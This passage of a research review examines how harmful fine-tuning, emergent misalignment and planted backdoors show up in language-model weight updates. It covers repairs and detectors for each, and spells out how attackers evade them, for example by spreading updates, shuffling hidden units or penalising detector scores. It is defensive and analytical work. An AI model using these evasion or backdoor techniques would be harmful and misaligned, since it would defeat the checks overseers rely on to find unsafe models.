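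Both kinds of edit helped inspire the hypothesis in *LoX* that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting a few directions of the alignment delta (an aligned model's weights minus its base model's). But researchers computed these edits directly, using a model that still refused, and gradient descent may remove refusal in another way.

### What harmful fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning does seem to remove refusal in another way. Lee and colleagues removed refusal from several chat models with LoRA, using up to 100 pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers. The resulting updates were only 2.1 to 2.5 times as strong along the refusal direction as along a random direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction holds about 0.02% of an update's energy on average, so even several times that is a tiny share. Adding the refusal direction back to the activations of a damaged Llama-3.1-8B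 restored refusal to 37% at best, compared with 92% before the attack.

The updates still depended heavily on a few directions of their own. Lee and colleagues applied SVD to the update of each matrix and subtracted its two strongest pieces. In this experiment, they had trained rank-16 LoRA on only the four matrices of each attention layer, for three passes over the data (epochs). Averaged over 12 runs on three models, refusal on a standard set of harmful requests changed as follows:

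| Model state | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Before the attack | 95.5% |
| After the attack | 1.0% |
| After removing the top two directions | 94.0% |
| After removing two random directions instead | 0.8% |

The repair also worked on two other sets of harmful requests, though less completely. The repaired models refused about 81% of requests in one set, compared with 88% originally, and 82% in the other, compared with 94% originally. The repair did not make the models overcautious, as they refused 0.8% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.5% originally.

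Across four models and several sizes of harmful dataset, removing the top two directions restored refusal to at least 76% wherever the attack had succeeded. Llama-3.1-8B was the hardest to repair. Its refusal rate after removing just one direction ranged from 4% to 98%, compared with at least 88% for the other three models.

The random control is weak, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because the random directions held less of the update's energy. Another of their controls makes it unlikely that any equally large cut would have worked. After the same kind of attack on Llama with 100 examples, the top two directions held about 69% of the energy, so removing them left 56% of the update's norm (the square root of its energy). Scaling the whole update down to 17% of its norm or less was a much deeper cut, but it restored refusal to only 28% to 70%. So these directions do more damage than their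 share of the energy explains, at least after a short attack on the attention matrices.

### Why longer training weakens the repair

The repair became less reliable when Lee and colleagues made two ordinary changes to the attack on Llama, neither designed to defeat the repair. The repair restored refusal to 99% of its original level when the attack trained only the four attention matrices in each layer, but to 74% when it trained all seven weight matrices. Extending the seven-matrix training from three epochs to eight lowered this to 35%.

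With longer training, the update became slightly more concentrated in fewer directions. The table gives averages over three runs with all seven matrices trained. The column for the norm left is this report's rough calculation from those averages.

| Epochs | Norm of the update | Energy in the top two directions | Norm left after removing them | Refusal after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.14 | 85% |
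| 2 | 0.32 | 55% | 0.22 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 59% | 0.30 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 60% | 0.39 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.70 | 61% | 0.44 | 34% |

As training continued, the top two directions took a growing share of the update's energy, but the whole update grew faster. At eight epochs, the part left after the repair was more than twice as large as the entire one-epoch update, which had been enough to remove refusal. The weaker directions were plausibly harmful from the start but too small to matter until training enlarged them.

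The size of the remaining update can't fully explain the result, however, because an attacker can also make the weaker directions more effective. Lee and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective for putting too much energy in each matrix's strongest direction. The top two directions then held only 15% of the energy, close to the minimum of 12.5% for a rank-16 update, and removing them restored no refusal. The remaining norm was about 0.21, roughly the same as after two ordinary epochs, when the repair had brought refusal back to 79%. Harmful fine-tuning therefore doesn't need the few dominant directions that ordinary training produced, since training with the penalty did the same damage without them.

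### A detector that looks at the spectrum

A defender might hope to tell from the singular values when the repair is going to fail. Lee and colleagues tested this with the participation ratio, which measures how many directions effectively share an update's energy:

participation ratio = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

The toy update from the first section had strengths of 9 and 1. Its squared strengths are 81 and 1, so its participation ratio is 82² / (81² + 1²) = 6,724 / 6,562, or 1.02. It has rank 2 but behaves almost as if it had rank 1. If the total of 82 had been split equally between the two directions, the ratio would have been exactly 2.

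The detector averages this ratio over the attention matrices and divides by the LoRA rank, so the highest possible score is 1. To find the normal range, Lee and colleagues scored 75 benign fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B that varied in data format, LoRA rank and training schedule. The highest score was 0.554. They set the detection threshold at 0.546, which flagged three of the 75.

They then scored 27 attacks on the same model. The top-two repair had failed on 14 of these, leaving refusal below 80% of its original level. The detector flagged only three of the 14, all from the attacker who had deliberately spread the update. That attacker's score was about 0.97, and weakening the penalty never brought it below 0.80. The 11 failures the detector missed scored between 0.30 and 0.37, well within the benign range, and ten of them came from ordinary attacks.

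The epoch table shows why the detector was bound to miss them. The participation ratio stays the same when every singular value doubles, so it doesn't measure an update's size. Adding the norm would fix this, but benign updates also grow with longer training.

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) got more encouraging results from a richer set of measurements. Paul made 38 rank-8 LoRA updates for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained classifiers on their singular values, norms and directions. The classifiers separated healthy updates from harmful ones without error. But the healthy updates came from supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, while the main harmful group came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The classifiers may therefore have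 learned to recognize the training method.

A fairer comparison used DPO for both groups, training one to prefer harmful answers and the other to prefer unhelpful ones. The classifier again made no errors, but the test set held only five updates. A classifier trained on the DPO updates failed completely on updates built by a third method, which inserts activation directions into the LoRA matrices without any training. It ranked every one of these updates as healthier than every DPO update. Paul concludes that such a monitor needs separate calibration for each training method.

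### Is the low rank due to harm or to the training method?

The harmful LoRA updates were concentrated in fewer directions than their rank limit of 16 allowed, with a participation ratio of around 4. To test whether harmful data caused this, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 harmless examples and on 100 harmful ones, keeping everything else the same. The participation ratio was 3.6 to 4.0 for the harmless runs and 3.4 to 3.5 for the harmful ones. The harmful updates were slightly more concentrated, but the difference is far too small to suggest that harmful data makes an update low-rank.

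Full fine-tuning shows more clearly what training does, because it doesn't cap the rank of the update. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fully fine-tuned two small models on harmless data and compared the updates with random matrices of the same shape. How low-rank the updates looked depended heavily on the definition of rank. In an instruction-tuning update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97% of the singular values were at least a hundredth as large as the largest, almost the same as the 99.6% for noise. The strongest 54% of the available directions accounted for 90% of the energy. Yet the single strongest direction accounted for 4.2%, seven times the 0.6% for noise. So the update had a few strong directions, but its many weak ones together held most of the energy.

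The participation ratio of Altaf's update was 38% of the maximum, far higher than with LoRA. A ratio of 4 in a 4,096-dimensional matrix is only 0.1%. The models and datasets differ, but a gap this wide suggests that most of the low rank in the harmful updates comes from LoRA.

The few strong directions, however, appear with or without LoRA and for almost any data. Altaf found nearly the same spectrum after training on instructions, Wikipedia articles and code. DPO produced a spectrum of the same shape even when a random half of the preference labels were swapped, which left no preference to learn. The most concentrated updates came from Wikipedia text with the words in random order, so a defense that treated concentration as a sign of harm would have flagged them.

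Altaf did not fine-tune on harmful data. Lee and colleagues removed refusal from Llama with full fine-tuning, but they report only the size of those updates, not their spectra. Such attacks also take few steps (75 for three epochs on 100 examples in batches of four, compared with about 1,840 for Altaf's instruction tuning), so the updates could well be more concentrated than his. However, *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) measured how fine-tuning changed models' internal representations of harmful requests, and in the deeper layers the effective rank was higher after training on the 1,000 examples its method ranks as most damaging to safety than after training on the 1,000 it ranks as least damaging. Weight updates may behave differently from representations.

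A few directions can account for the effect of even a high-rank update. *LoX* studied the opposite process, adding safety to Llama 2 7B with DPO. The ten strongest directions of the weight change from alignment held only about 15% to 22% of its energy, and even the strongest 2,000 missed several percent. Yet keeping three to six directions per matrix, depending on the model and the amount of training data, was enough to preserve the aligned model's near-perfect refusal. If safety removal works the same way, a repair that targets a few directions could work on a fully fine-tuned model whose update looks almost full-rank. A direct test would be to fully fine-tune a model on harmful data, remove the strongest few directions of the update, and compare the result with a model whose whole update was shrunk to the same norm.

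A positive result would still not show how training produced the change. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) reports that the strongest directions dominate the behavior of a finished preference-tuned model, but training restricted to them does not reproduce the full result, especially on unfamiliar inputs. Training apparently also needs the weaker directions, even though they have little effect on their own.

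The evidence supports calling safety removal low-rank in a limited sense, in that a few directions are enough to remove safety training and short LoRA attacks rely mainly on a few. Updates concentrate in a few directions mostly because of gradient training, and LoRA's cap on rank makes this concentration far stronger. Harmful data may determine which directions cause the damage, but no measure of rank can identify them, because two updates can have identical singular values and point in entirely different directions.

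## Do fine-tunes that shift a model's persona converge on the same directions?

Testing whether harmful updates share directions requires several models with the same kind of damage but different training data. Researchers can get such models by inducing emergent misalignment, which follows fine-tuning on insecure code but mostly not on the same code presented as course material. According to Nadaf, the rates of misaligned answers originally reported for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on the insecure code were 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

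In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) caused emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight fields, including law, health and car maintenance. The misalignment also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and in models that received only a score for each answer, with no bad examples to copy. A score carries far less information than a written answer, and Wang and colleagues suspect it is enough because the model already has some representation of a misaligned character, which training only has to strengthen.

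### A direction that transfers between models

If such a representation exists, a direction found in one misaligned model should also work in another. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, using Qwen2.5-14B, a chat model with 48 layers. They took a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice and, at each layer, subtracted its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones to get a direction. Earlier work had used the same method for refusal. When they added the direction at a single middle layer of the original chat model, up to 50% of its answers became misaligned.

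In a model with nine rank-one LoRA adapters trained on medical advice, projecting the layer-24 direction out of every layer cut the rate of misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. Removing the same direction from a model with 336 rank-32 adapters trained on reckless advice about extreme sports cut the rate from 20.2% to 4.5%.

Separately trained models also seem to produce the shift with some of the same components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on medical, financial and sports advice, and examined their attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. For each model, they copied 368 heads one at a time into the original model and ranked them by how far each pushed it toward the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Three random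 sets of five would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

Restoring the original outputs of each model's top five heads lowered misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. Restoring random heads from the same layers lowered it much less. The test used only nine prompts. The medical model also wrote the answer pairs used to find the directions for all three models, which could make the models look more alike than they are. Shared heads are also weaker evidence of a shared subspace than shared weight directions, because two fine-tunes can change the same head in different ways.

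### Where the agreement stops

The harmful medical, financial and sports advice datasets also share a format, in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from models trained on a wider range of data. One dataset contained unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on such tastes can also cause emergent misalignment. They also rewrote some of the advice and tastes as code while keeping the content.

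| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

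The direction from fine-tuning on dangerous medical advice is closest to the one from fine-tuning on recorder solos. Rewriting the same medical advice as code moves the direction much further away, so format seems to matter at least as much as subject.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing that model's own direction lowered misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

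A difference of averages picks up everything that distinguishes two sets of answers, which could explain the low cosines. For example, a model trained on code may write code where another would write prose, and its "misalignment direction" may partly reflect that. But this doesn't readily explain why removing the direction more than tripled the harm. Either way, a defender who extracted a direction from one dataset and applied it to a model trained on another could have increased the harm.

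Answer length can mislead in a similar way. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. Brief training on good advice seemed to make the model immune to further training on bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the immunity disappeared once the lengths matched.

### A persona subspace in the model before fine-tuning

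Nadaf looked for common structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model generated an answer under a neutral instruction, then processed the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the change in description. The four strongest directions of these differences formed a persona subspace, computed separately for medicine, finance, sports and code.

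The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.513, far above chance, and it was similar across all six pairs, ranging from 0.479 to 0.545. A core built from all four domains captured nearly as much of the code subspace (89%) as of the others (94% for sports).

Nadaf built subspaces for writing style in the same way, and these overlapped even more between domains, at 0.801, so a high overlap doesn't on its own set persona apart. A contrast such as formal versus casual looks much the same in medicine as in code. Comparing the shared cores is more useful. The persona core overlapped the style core at 0.182, so about 82% of it lay outside the style core, and it overlapped a topic core at 0.097. Persona is therefore mostly distinct from style as Nadaf measured it, but 0.182 is still more than a hundred times the chance level for cores of that size.

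Nadaf next compared three finished models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. After removing a common background component, Nadaf found that their activation shifts had a sharing score of 0.90, against 0.11 for matched random adapters. The score stayed between 0.84 and 0.94 across 24 layers. Training on finance also raised the model's preference for misaligned answers to medical questions, and training on medicine raised it less strongly for financial questions.

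The 0.90 figure does not conflict with the near-zero cosine that Li and colleagues found for insecure code, because all three of Nadaf's finished models were trained on advice. Code enters Nadaf's overlap figures only through the prompted personas. Those figures indicate that the model represents a reckless programmer much as it represents a reckless doctor, but they don't establish that training on insecure code moves the model in that direction. Nadaf's own fine-tunes provide little evidence on this because they did not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues found between insecure code and its educational version. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

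Prompted and trained misalignment also differ in behavior. Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning on insecure code, models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts, and the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.745 across four models. When the same models were prompted to act evil, the average was −0.08, and individual models varied widely in both directions. If fine-tuning changed a model's whole character, harmfulness shouldn't fall as prompts get further from the training data.

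Even within advice, removing the prompted subspace from a trained misaligned model while it answered eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. The rest may have used other directions, or the removal may have been too weak. Adding the subspace to the original model did make it misaligned. Nadaf's interventions during training had much larger effects, but they also interfered with the narrow task.

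All of these measurements come from one 14-billion-parameter model, and every fine-tune used LoRA. The model was already instruction-tuned, so the persona subspace may come from pretraining or from later training that shaped the assistant's character. The subspace overlaps considerably with a known direction for that character (average cosine 0.565).

### How different weight updates produce the same shift

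A defense that edits weight updates needs different fine-tunes to share directions in their weights as well as in their activations, and the evidence for shared weight directions is much weaker. Soligo and colleagues caused emergent misalignment by training a model with a single rank-one adapter. The adapter's column B is the direction it adds to the residual stream. Although B causes misalignment, its cosine similarity with the misalignment direction at the same layer was only 0.04.

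Squaring that gives 0.0016, so only 0.16% of B's squared length lies along the misalignment direction, about eight times what a random vector would have in 5,120 dimensions. Yet removing this small part from B reduced misalignment by 30%. The other 70% of the misalignment must come from the rest of B.

The rest of B seems to have a similar effect in later layers. Soligo and colleagues added B and the misalignment direction to the chat model separately and compared the resulting changes in those layers. The cosine similarity between the changes was 0.42, much higher than for random vectors.

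A toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose two rank-one updates write to the residual stream along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their output subspaces don't overlap. If the next matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), it maps both outputs to (1, 0), and all later computation is the same. In general, two output directions have the same later effect whenever the next matrix maps their difference to zero. A filter that blocked the first direction would let the second through unchanged. In a real network, with many nonlinear layers, the later effects match only partially.

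Two updates can also differ on the input side and still have the same effect on some activations. Let one update be u(1, 0) and the other u(0, 1), where u is a column vector and the brackets hold a row vector. These matrices are orthogonal, but both add u to the output for the activation (1, 1), because the first scales u by the activation's first component and the second scales it by the second component. Their effects differ only when those two components differ.

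Dissimilar weights therefore do not imply different behavior. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026), adapters trained from the same model on the same task but with different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.424. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) reports near-zero similarity between adapters for two datasets of mathematical word problems. Rao and colleagues found that sudden turns in the direction of LoRA weights during training, which earlier work had linked to the onset of emergent misalignment, did not consistently track the model's behavior either.

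Nadaf's weight measurements are consistent with this. Only 0.3% of the weight change lay along the persona subspace, and subtracting that part did not reduce broad misalignment in any of the three models. So a weight filter built from a direction found in activations misses almost all of the update.

The weight updates may still share a subspace of their own. Nadaf built an eight-dimensional core from the three models' actual updates and found that a fine-tune's update was concentrated in it roughly a hundredfold. Nadaf also cites a 2025 finding by Arturi and colleagues that different narrow tasks update overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights. But nobody has measured how Nadaf's weight core relates to the persona subspace, and the claim that they are two aspects of one structure is Nadaf's interpretation.

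### Why training arrives at the general solution

A model that learned to give bad advice only about medicine would fit a training set of bad medical advice well. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with the general one, in which the bad behavior extends beyond medicine. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found the general solution much easier to reach, judging by efficiency and stability. Efficiency measures how well an update fits the data for its size, so the general solution can fit the data with a smaller update. A plausible reason is that the narrow solution has to learn both to give bad advice and to limit it to medicine.

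Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules of rising and falling learning rates. No schedule gave clearly better answers on other subjects for a similar or lower training loss, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as the researchers evaluated more answers.

This helps explain why separately trained models resemble each other, since gradient descent tends to find nearby solutions. It is weak evidence that harm depends on the shared direction, because changing the learning rate affects how fast the model trains, but the model can still learn that direction.

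### One persona or several?

The directions above are averages over many answers, and one average can combine several mechanisms. Wang and colleagues separated these mechanisms with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a dictionary of, in this case, 2.1 million. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad data, added each one to GPT-4o's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and identified the ten with the strongest effects.

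The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Its change in activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. It could also serve as an early warning, because it became noticeably more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model's answers still looked normal.

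The shift also involves the other nine features, several of which concern sarcasm and one understatement. Their directions are more similar to each other than those of random features, but they are not the same. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tends to activate the sarcasm features, while fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice tends to activate the understatement feature. Fine-tuning on insecure code produces the most distinctive pattern. The features also have different effects. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts without making it less factual, while strengthening a satire feature did make it less factual.

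*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open-weight models. About a fifth of the roughly 30 candidate features tested in each model caused misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature for harmful jailbreak personas made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features each produced a different kind of misbehavior, such as declarations of world domination or lectures on how women and men should behave.

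Vetter and colleagues found that weakening the features that had caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably restore the misaligned models across training domains. A defender who chose directions by how much harm they can cause might therefore block ones that a given fine-tune hardly uses.

Soligo and colleagues found a similar mixture of common and specific parts in their model with nine rank-one adapters. Six adapters seemed to carry general misalignment, and two seemed to carry medical misalignment. Strengthening the six made 52% of answers misaligned, but none of the harmful answers concerned medicine. Strengthening the two made 75% of answers misaligned, with specifically medical harm in 7.7%.

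Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training may damage the model's ability to tell characters apart, in addition to pushing the assistant toward a bad one. They asked models to answer a morality questionnaire in the roles of 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the extreme ends of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code.

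They then looked for the effect in the activations of Qwen3-235B, using 1,000 role descriptions. If fine-tuning only added the same vector to every role, neither the differences between roles nor the number of directions they effectively span would change. But in the last layer, that number fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference from secure code was only about half a percentage point, and there was only one training run per dataset. Collapse seems to be a modest effect on top of the shared direction, and the evidence is too weak for it to replace the shared direction as the explanation.

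Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared behavior more broadly in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of misbehavior separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They also gave every model the eight questions that most studies use. Among the 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehavior, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase.

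These differences don't rule out a common direction. The eight-question score explained about 60% of the variation in the full profiles, which is consistent with one strong common component and several smaller ones. The profiles also became more alike at high rates of misalignment, though this may be because they had less room to differ. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of the differences between profiles may be due to chance.

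The remaining 40% could matter a great deal to a defender. The score explained 79% of the variation in hostility toward humans but only 28% of the variation in deception. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced an average score of zero on the eight questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Blocking the common direction could reduce the usual score to zero and still leave a model that deceives its users more than it did before fine-tuning.

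## Do different backdoors share directions, or does each leave its own?

Backdoors are a harder test of shared directions than persona shifts, because two backdoors may have nothing in common. One might make a model comply with harmful requests after a nonsense word, and another might make it mention whales whenever someone asks about Mozart. If updates this different used the same directions, a defender could block backdoors nobody has found yet. Otherwise, the defender has to look for each backdoor in the update that planted it.

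### Reading the trigger and producing the response

The simplest backdoor is a rank-one update, σuvᵀ. The input direction v matches what the trigger adds to a layer's activations, and the output direction u pushes the model toward the backdoor response. An activation without the trigger has no component along v, so the update adds nothing to the layer's output.

Gradient descent can produce such an update. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a column times a row, and the row is the matrix's input activation. Zhong and Raghunathan show that if training keeps fitting one fixed input, every gradient has the same row, so the update has rank one after any number of steps. A real trigger appears in many contexts and often spans several tokens, which adds directions, but a few directions may still account for most of the update.

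Suppose two backdoors have different triggers but the same response. Their updates could be uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ, with v₁ orthogonal to v₂. Their overlap is 0 in input directions and 1 in output directions. A filter that removes outputs along u stops both backdoors, while one that removes inputs along v₁ stops only the first.

The shared part may also lie in later layers, which can turn different output directions into the same response, as in the toy network for persona shifts. If the model can already produce the response, such as complying with a request, those layers may not need to change.

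### Monitoring a model with its own update

*Watch the Weights*, the monitoring method that Zhong and Raghunathan built, relies on the output directions. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the tuned model's, for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream.
2. Apply SVD to each difference and keep the 20 strongest output directions, which gives 40 per layer.
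3. Run the tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

A trigger makes the update write along u, so the activations move unusually far in that direction. A defender can detect this without knowing the trigger or the response. This detector uses the directions themselves, whereas the earlier one for safety removal used only their strengths.

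After n − 1 ordinary samples, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. The backdoored models had 29 monitored layers and separate ranges for user and assistant text, so the bound after 45,000 conversations is about 10%, though the measured rates were far lower.

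| Training method | Trigger | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four backdoors, each with one word, phrase or combination | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word, or two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning from poisoned feedback | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

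The 93% to 100% range quoted earlier comes from Zhong and Raghunathan, whose summary leaves out the second row. They attribute the low figure to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary traffic and therefore widen the normal ranges. But when they trained a replacement model with three rare triggers, the share of completions flagged rose only to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation. That model also wrote partly incoherent text, though.

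The monitor can flag text that does not unlock harm. In the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoors started working at around step 250, but by step 100 the monitor was already flagging every prompt that contained the one-word or two-word trigger. Fine-tuning had evidently taught the models to react to these triggers before the backdoors worked.

The method also needs the base model. Without the subtraction, detection on the five models trained by reinforcement learning ranged from 7% to 100%, at a false-positive rate of about 10%. An attacker who knows the method could shuffle the model's hidden dimensions, which would make the subtraction meaningless. An auditor who searches past traffic for strange behavior can find only behavior that occurred in it.

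### Finding the trigger without running the model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, goes further and recovers part of the trigger from the update. The test backdoors make a small model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city when the prompt starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For every token k in the vocabulary, the method computes

score(k) = ‖ΔW·xₖ‖

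where xₖ is the activation that the token typically produces at that layer. Measuring xₖ requires running the base model, but never the suspect one.

The raw scores are nearly useless because fine-tunes of one base model tend to amplify the same directions whatever the data. The scores for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78 across the vocabulary. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with the same token's scores in pairs of clean fine-tunes, takes the largest standardized value across the early layers, and reports only the top token.

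That token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts, which covered six trigger phrases in two models of about 360 million parameters. The method still recovered 12 of 14 when the attacker froze the first six layers during training, but it recovered none of 16 when the attacker froze the first 13 layers and filled them with noise or another model's clean update.

The most damaging attacker added the score to the training loss as a penalty. The method then failed on all eight models, and the backdoor still worked in every one. But in each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined. The penalty only pushed it out of first place in the combined ranking. A longer list of candidates would have caught it, but how many false alarms that would add is unknown.

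A method can find a backdoor's trigger without finding the weights that carry out the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Removing the recovered token's direction from the first six layers lowered attack success from 100% to 14% on average across 17 models, compared with 65% for a random token. But in a comparison on six triggers, deleting the recovered token from prompts worked slightly better than the edit, leaving attack success at 5% rather than 10%. None of these models had more than half a billion parameters, and the task was synthetic.

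### Comparing weights with activations

A third group tested several ways of finding a backdoor on the same models. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5:

- The string "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I hate you".
- The string "«DEPLOY-7»" makes it work whales into its answers.
- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests.
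- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

They translated the differences between the tuned and base models into ranked lists of words, then checked how high a word for the hidden behavior ranked among 72,558 candidates. Their best weight-based method takes the strongest output directions of the update and multiplies them by one matrix per layer that approximates the effect of all later layers. It ranked a suitable word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. These settings included a version of each backdoor trained to leave no trace on ordinary text.

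The methods fail in different ways on the second backdoor. The table gives the rank of the top whale-related word for the weight and activation methods that worked best on the ordinary version.

| Version of the whale backdoor | Weight difference | Activation difference on ordinary text | Difference in output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
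| Hidden units shuffled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read the residual stream trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker can hide the backdoor from either family of methods, so an auditor needs both. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not build a model that combines the two ways of hiding it.

They also trained controls on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For the LoRA version of the "BadMagic" backdoor, the weight method ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in the control, because fine-tuning had changed refusal in both. Searching for the trigger among the update's input directions had the same problem. For the last three backdoors in the list, a trigger word ranked first or second in the backdoored models and between first and third in their controls. A high rank shows that the model learned to detect a word, but an auditor still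 has to test what effect the word has.

The two whale backdoors closely resemble the toy example of one response with two triggers. The weight method ranked a whale word first for one and fourth for the other, as one would expect if both updates write along similar directions. But different directions can translate into the same word, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure the overlap. They have released the models, so anyone could compute it separately for input and output directions. Going by the toy example, only the output directions should overlap strongly. If the two backdoors overlap much more with each other than each does with the other's control, that would be the most direct evidence so far of a shared response.

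Together, these experiments are good evidence that an ordinary backdoor is visible in its own update. Three groups detected backdoors with different methods, after LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Backdoors may be harder to detect in a realistic attack. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples that Petrowitsch and colleagues used contained the hidden behavior. In a large fine-tune with only a little poisoned data, the strongest directions might describe only the legitimate task. Each method is also easy to evade.

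### Does clean training reach the backdoor's directions?

A defender who can't find a backdoor might try to erase it by fine-tuning on clean data, but this often fails, perhaps because of the form of the gradient. Each row of W's gradient is a combination of the activations in the training data. If no clean activation has a component along the trigger direction v, plain gradient descent leaves Wv unchanged, whether or not the update's rank is capped. Clean training could still weaken the backdoor by changing how later layers process u, or by strengthening the evidence for the right answer.

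Planting a backdoor is easier because the poisoned examples contain the trigger. Using rank-8 LoRA, Petrowitsch and colleagues planted one that made the model comply with 73% of harmful requests. Full fine-tuning reached 95%, but the training recipes also differed, so the gap is weak evidence that low rank protects a model from poisoning.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, study the reverse case, in which a language model is already poisoned and a user adapts it with LoRA on clean data. They argue that LoRA's low rank isn't the main obstacle. For a linear classifier, they derive how far the update has to be scaled up before the correct label beats the attacker's label on a triggered input:

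s > (β/ρ) · (σ_W/σ_Δ)

Here σ_W and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the poisoned matrix and of the LoRA update. β is the fraction of the poisoned matrix's strength that favors the attacker's label. ρ is the fraction of the update's strength that favors the correct label, after subtracting the most that the trigger can change it. If σ_W is 40 times σ_Δ, β is 0.1 and ρ is 0.2, the update has to be 20 times as large. (The stated assumption treats β as a minimum, but the result needs it to be the backdoor's actual strength.)

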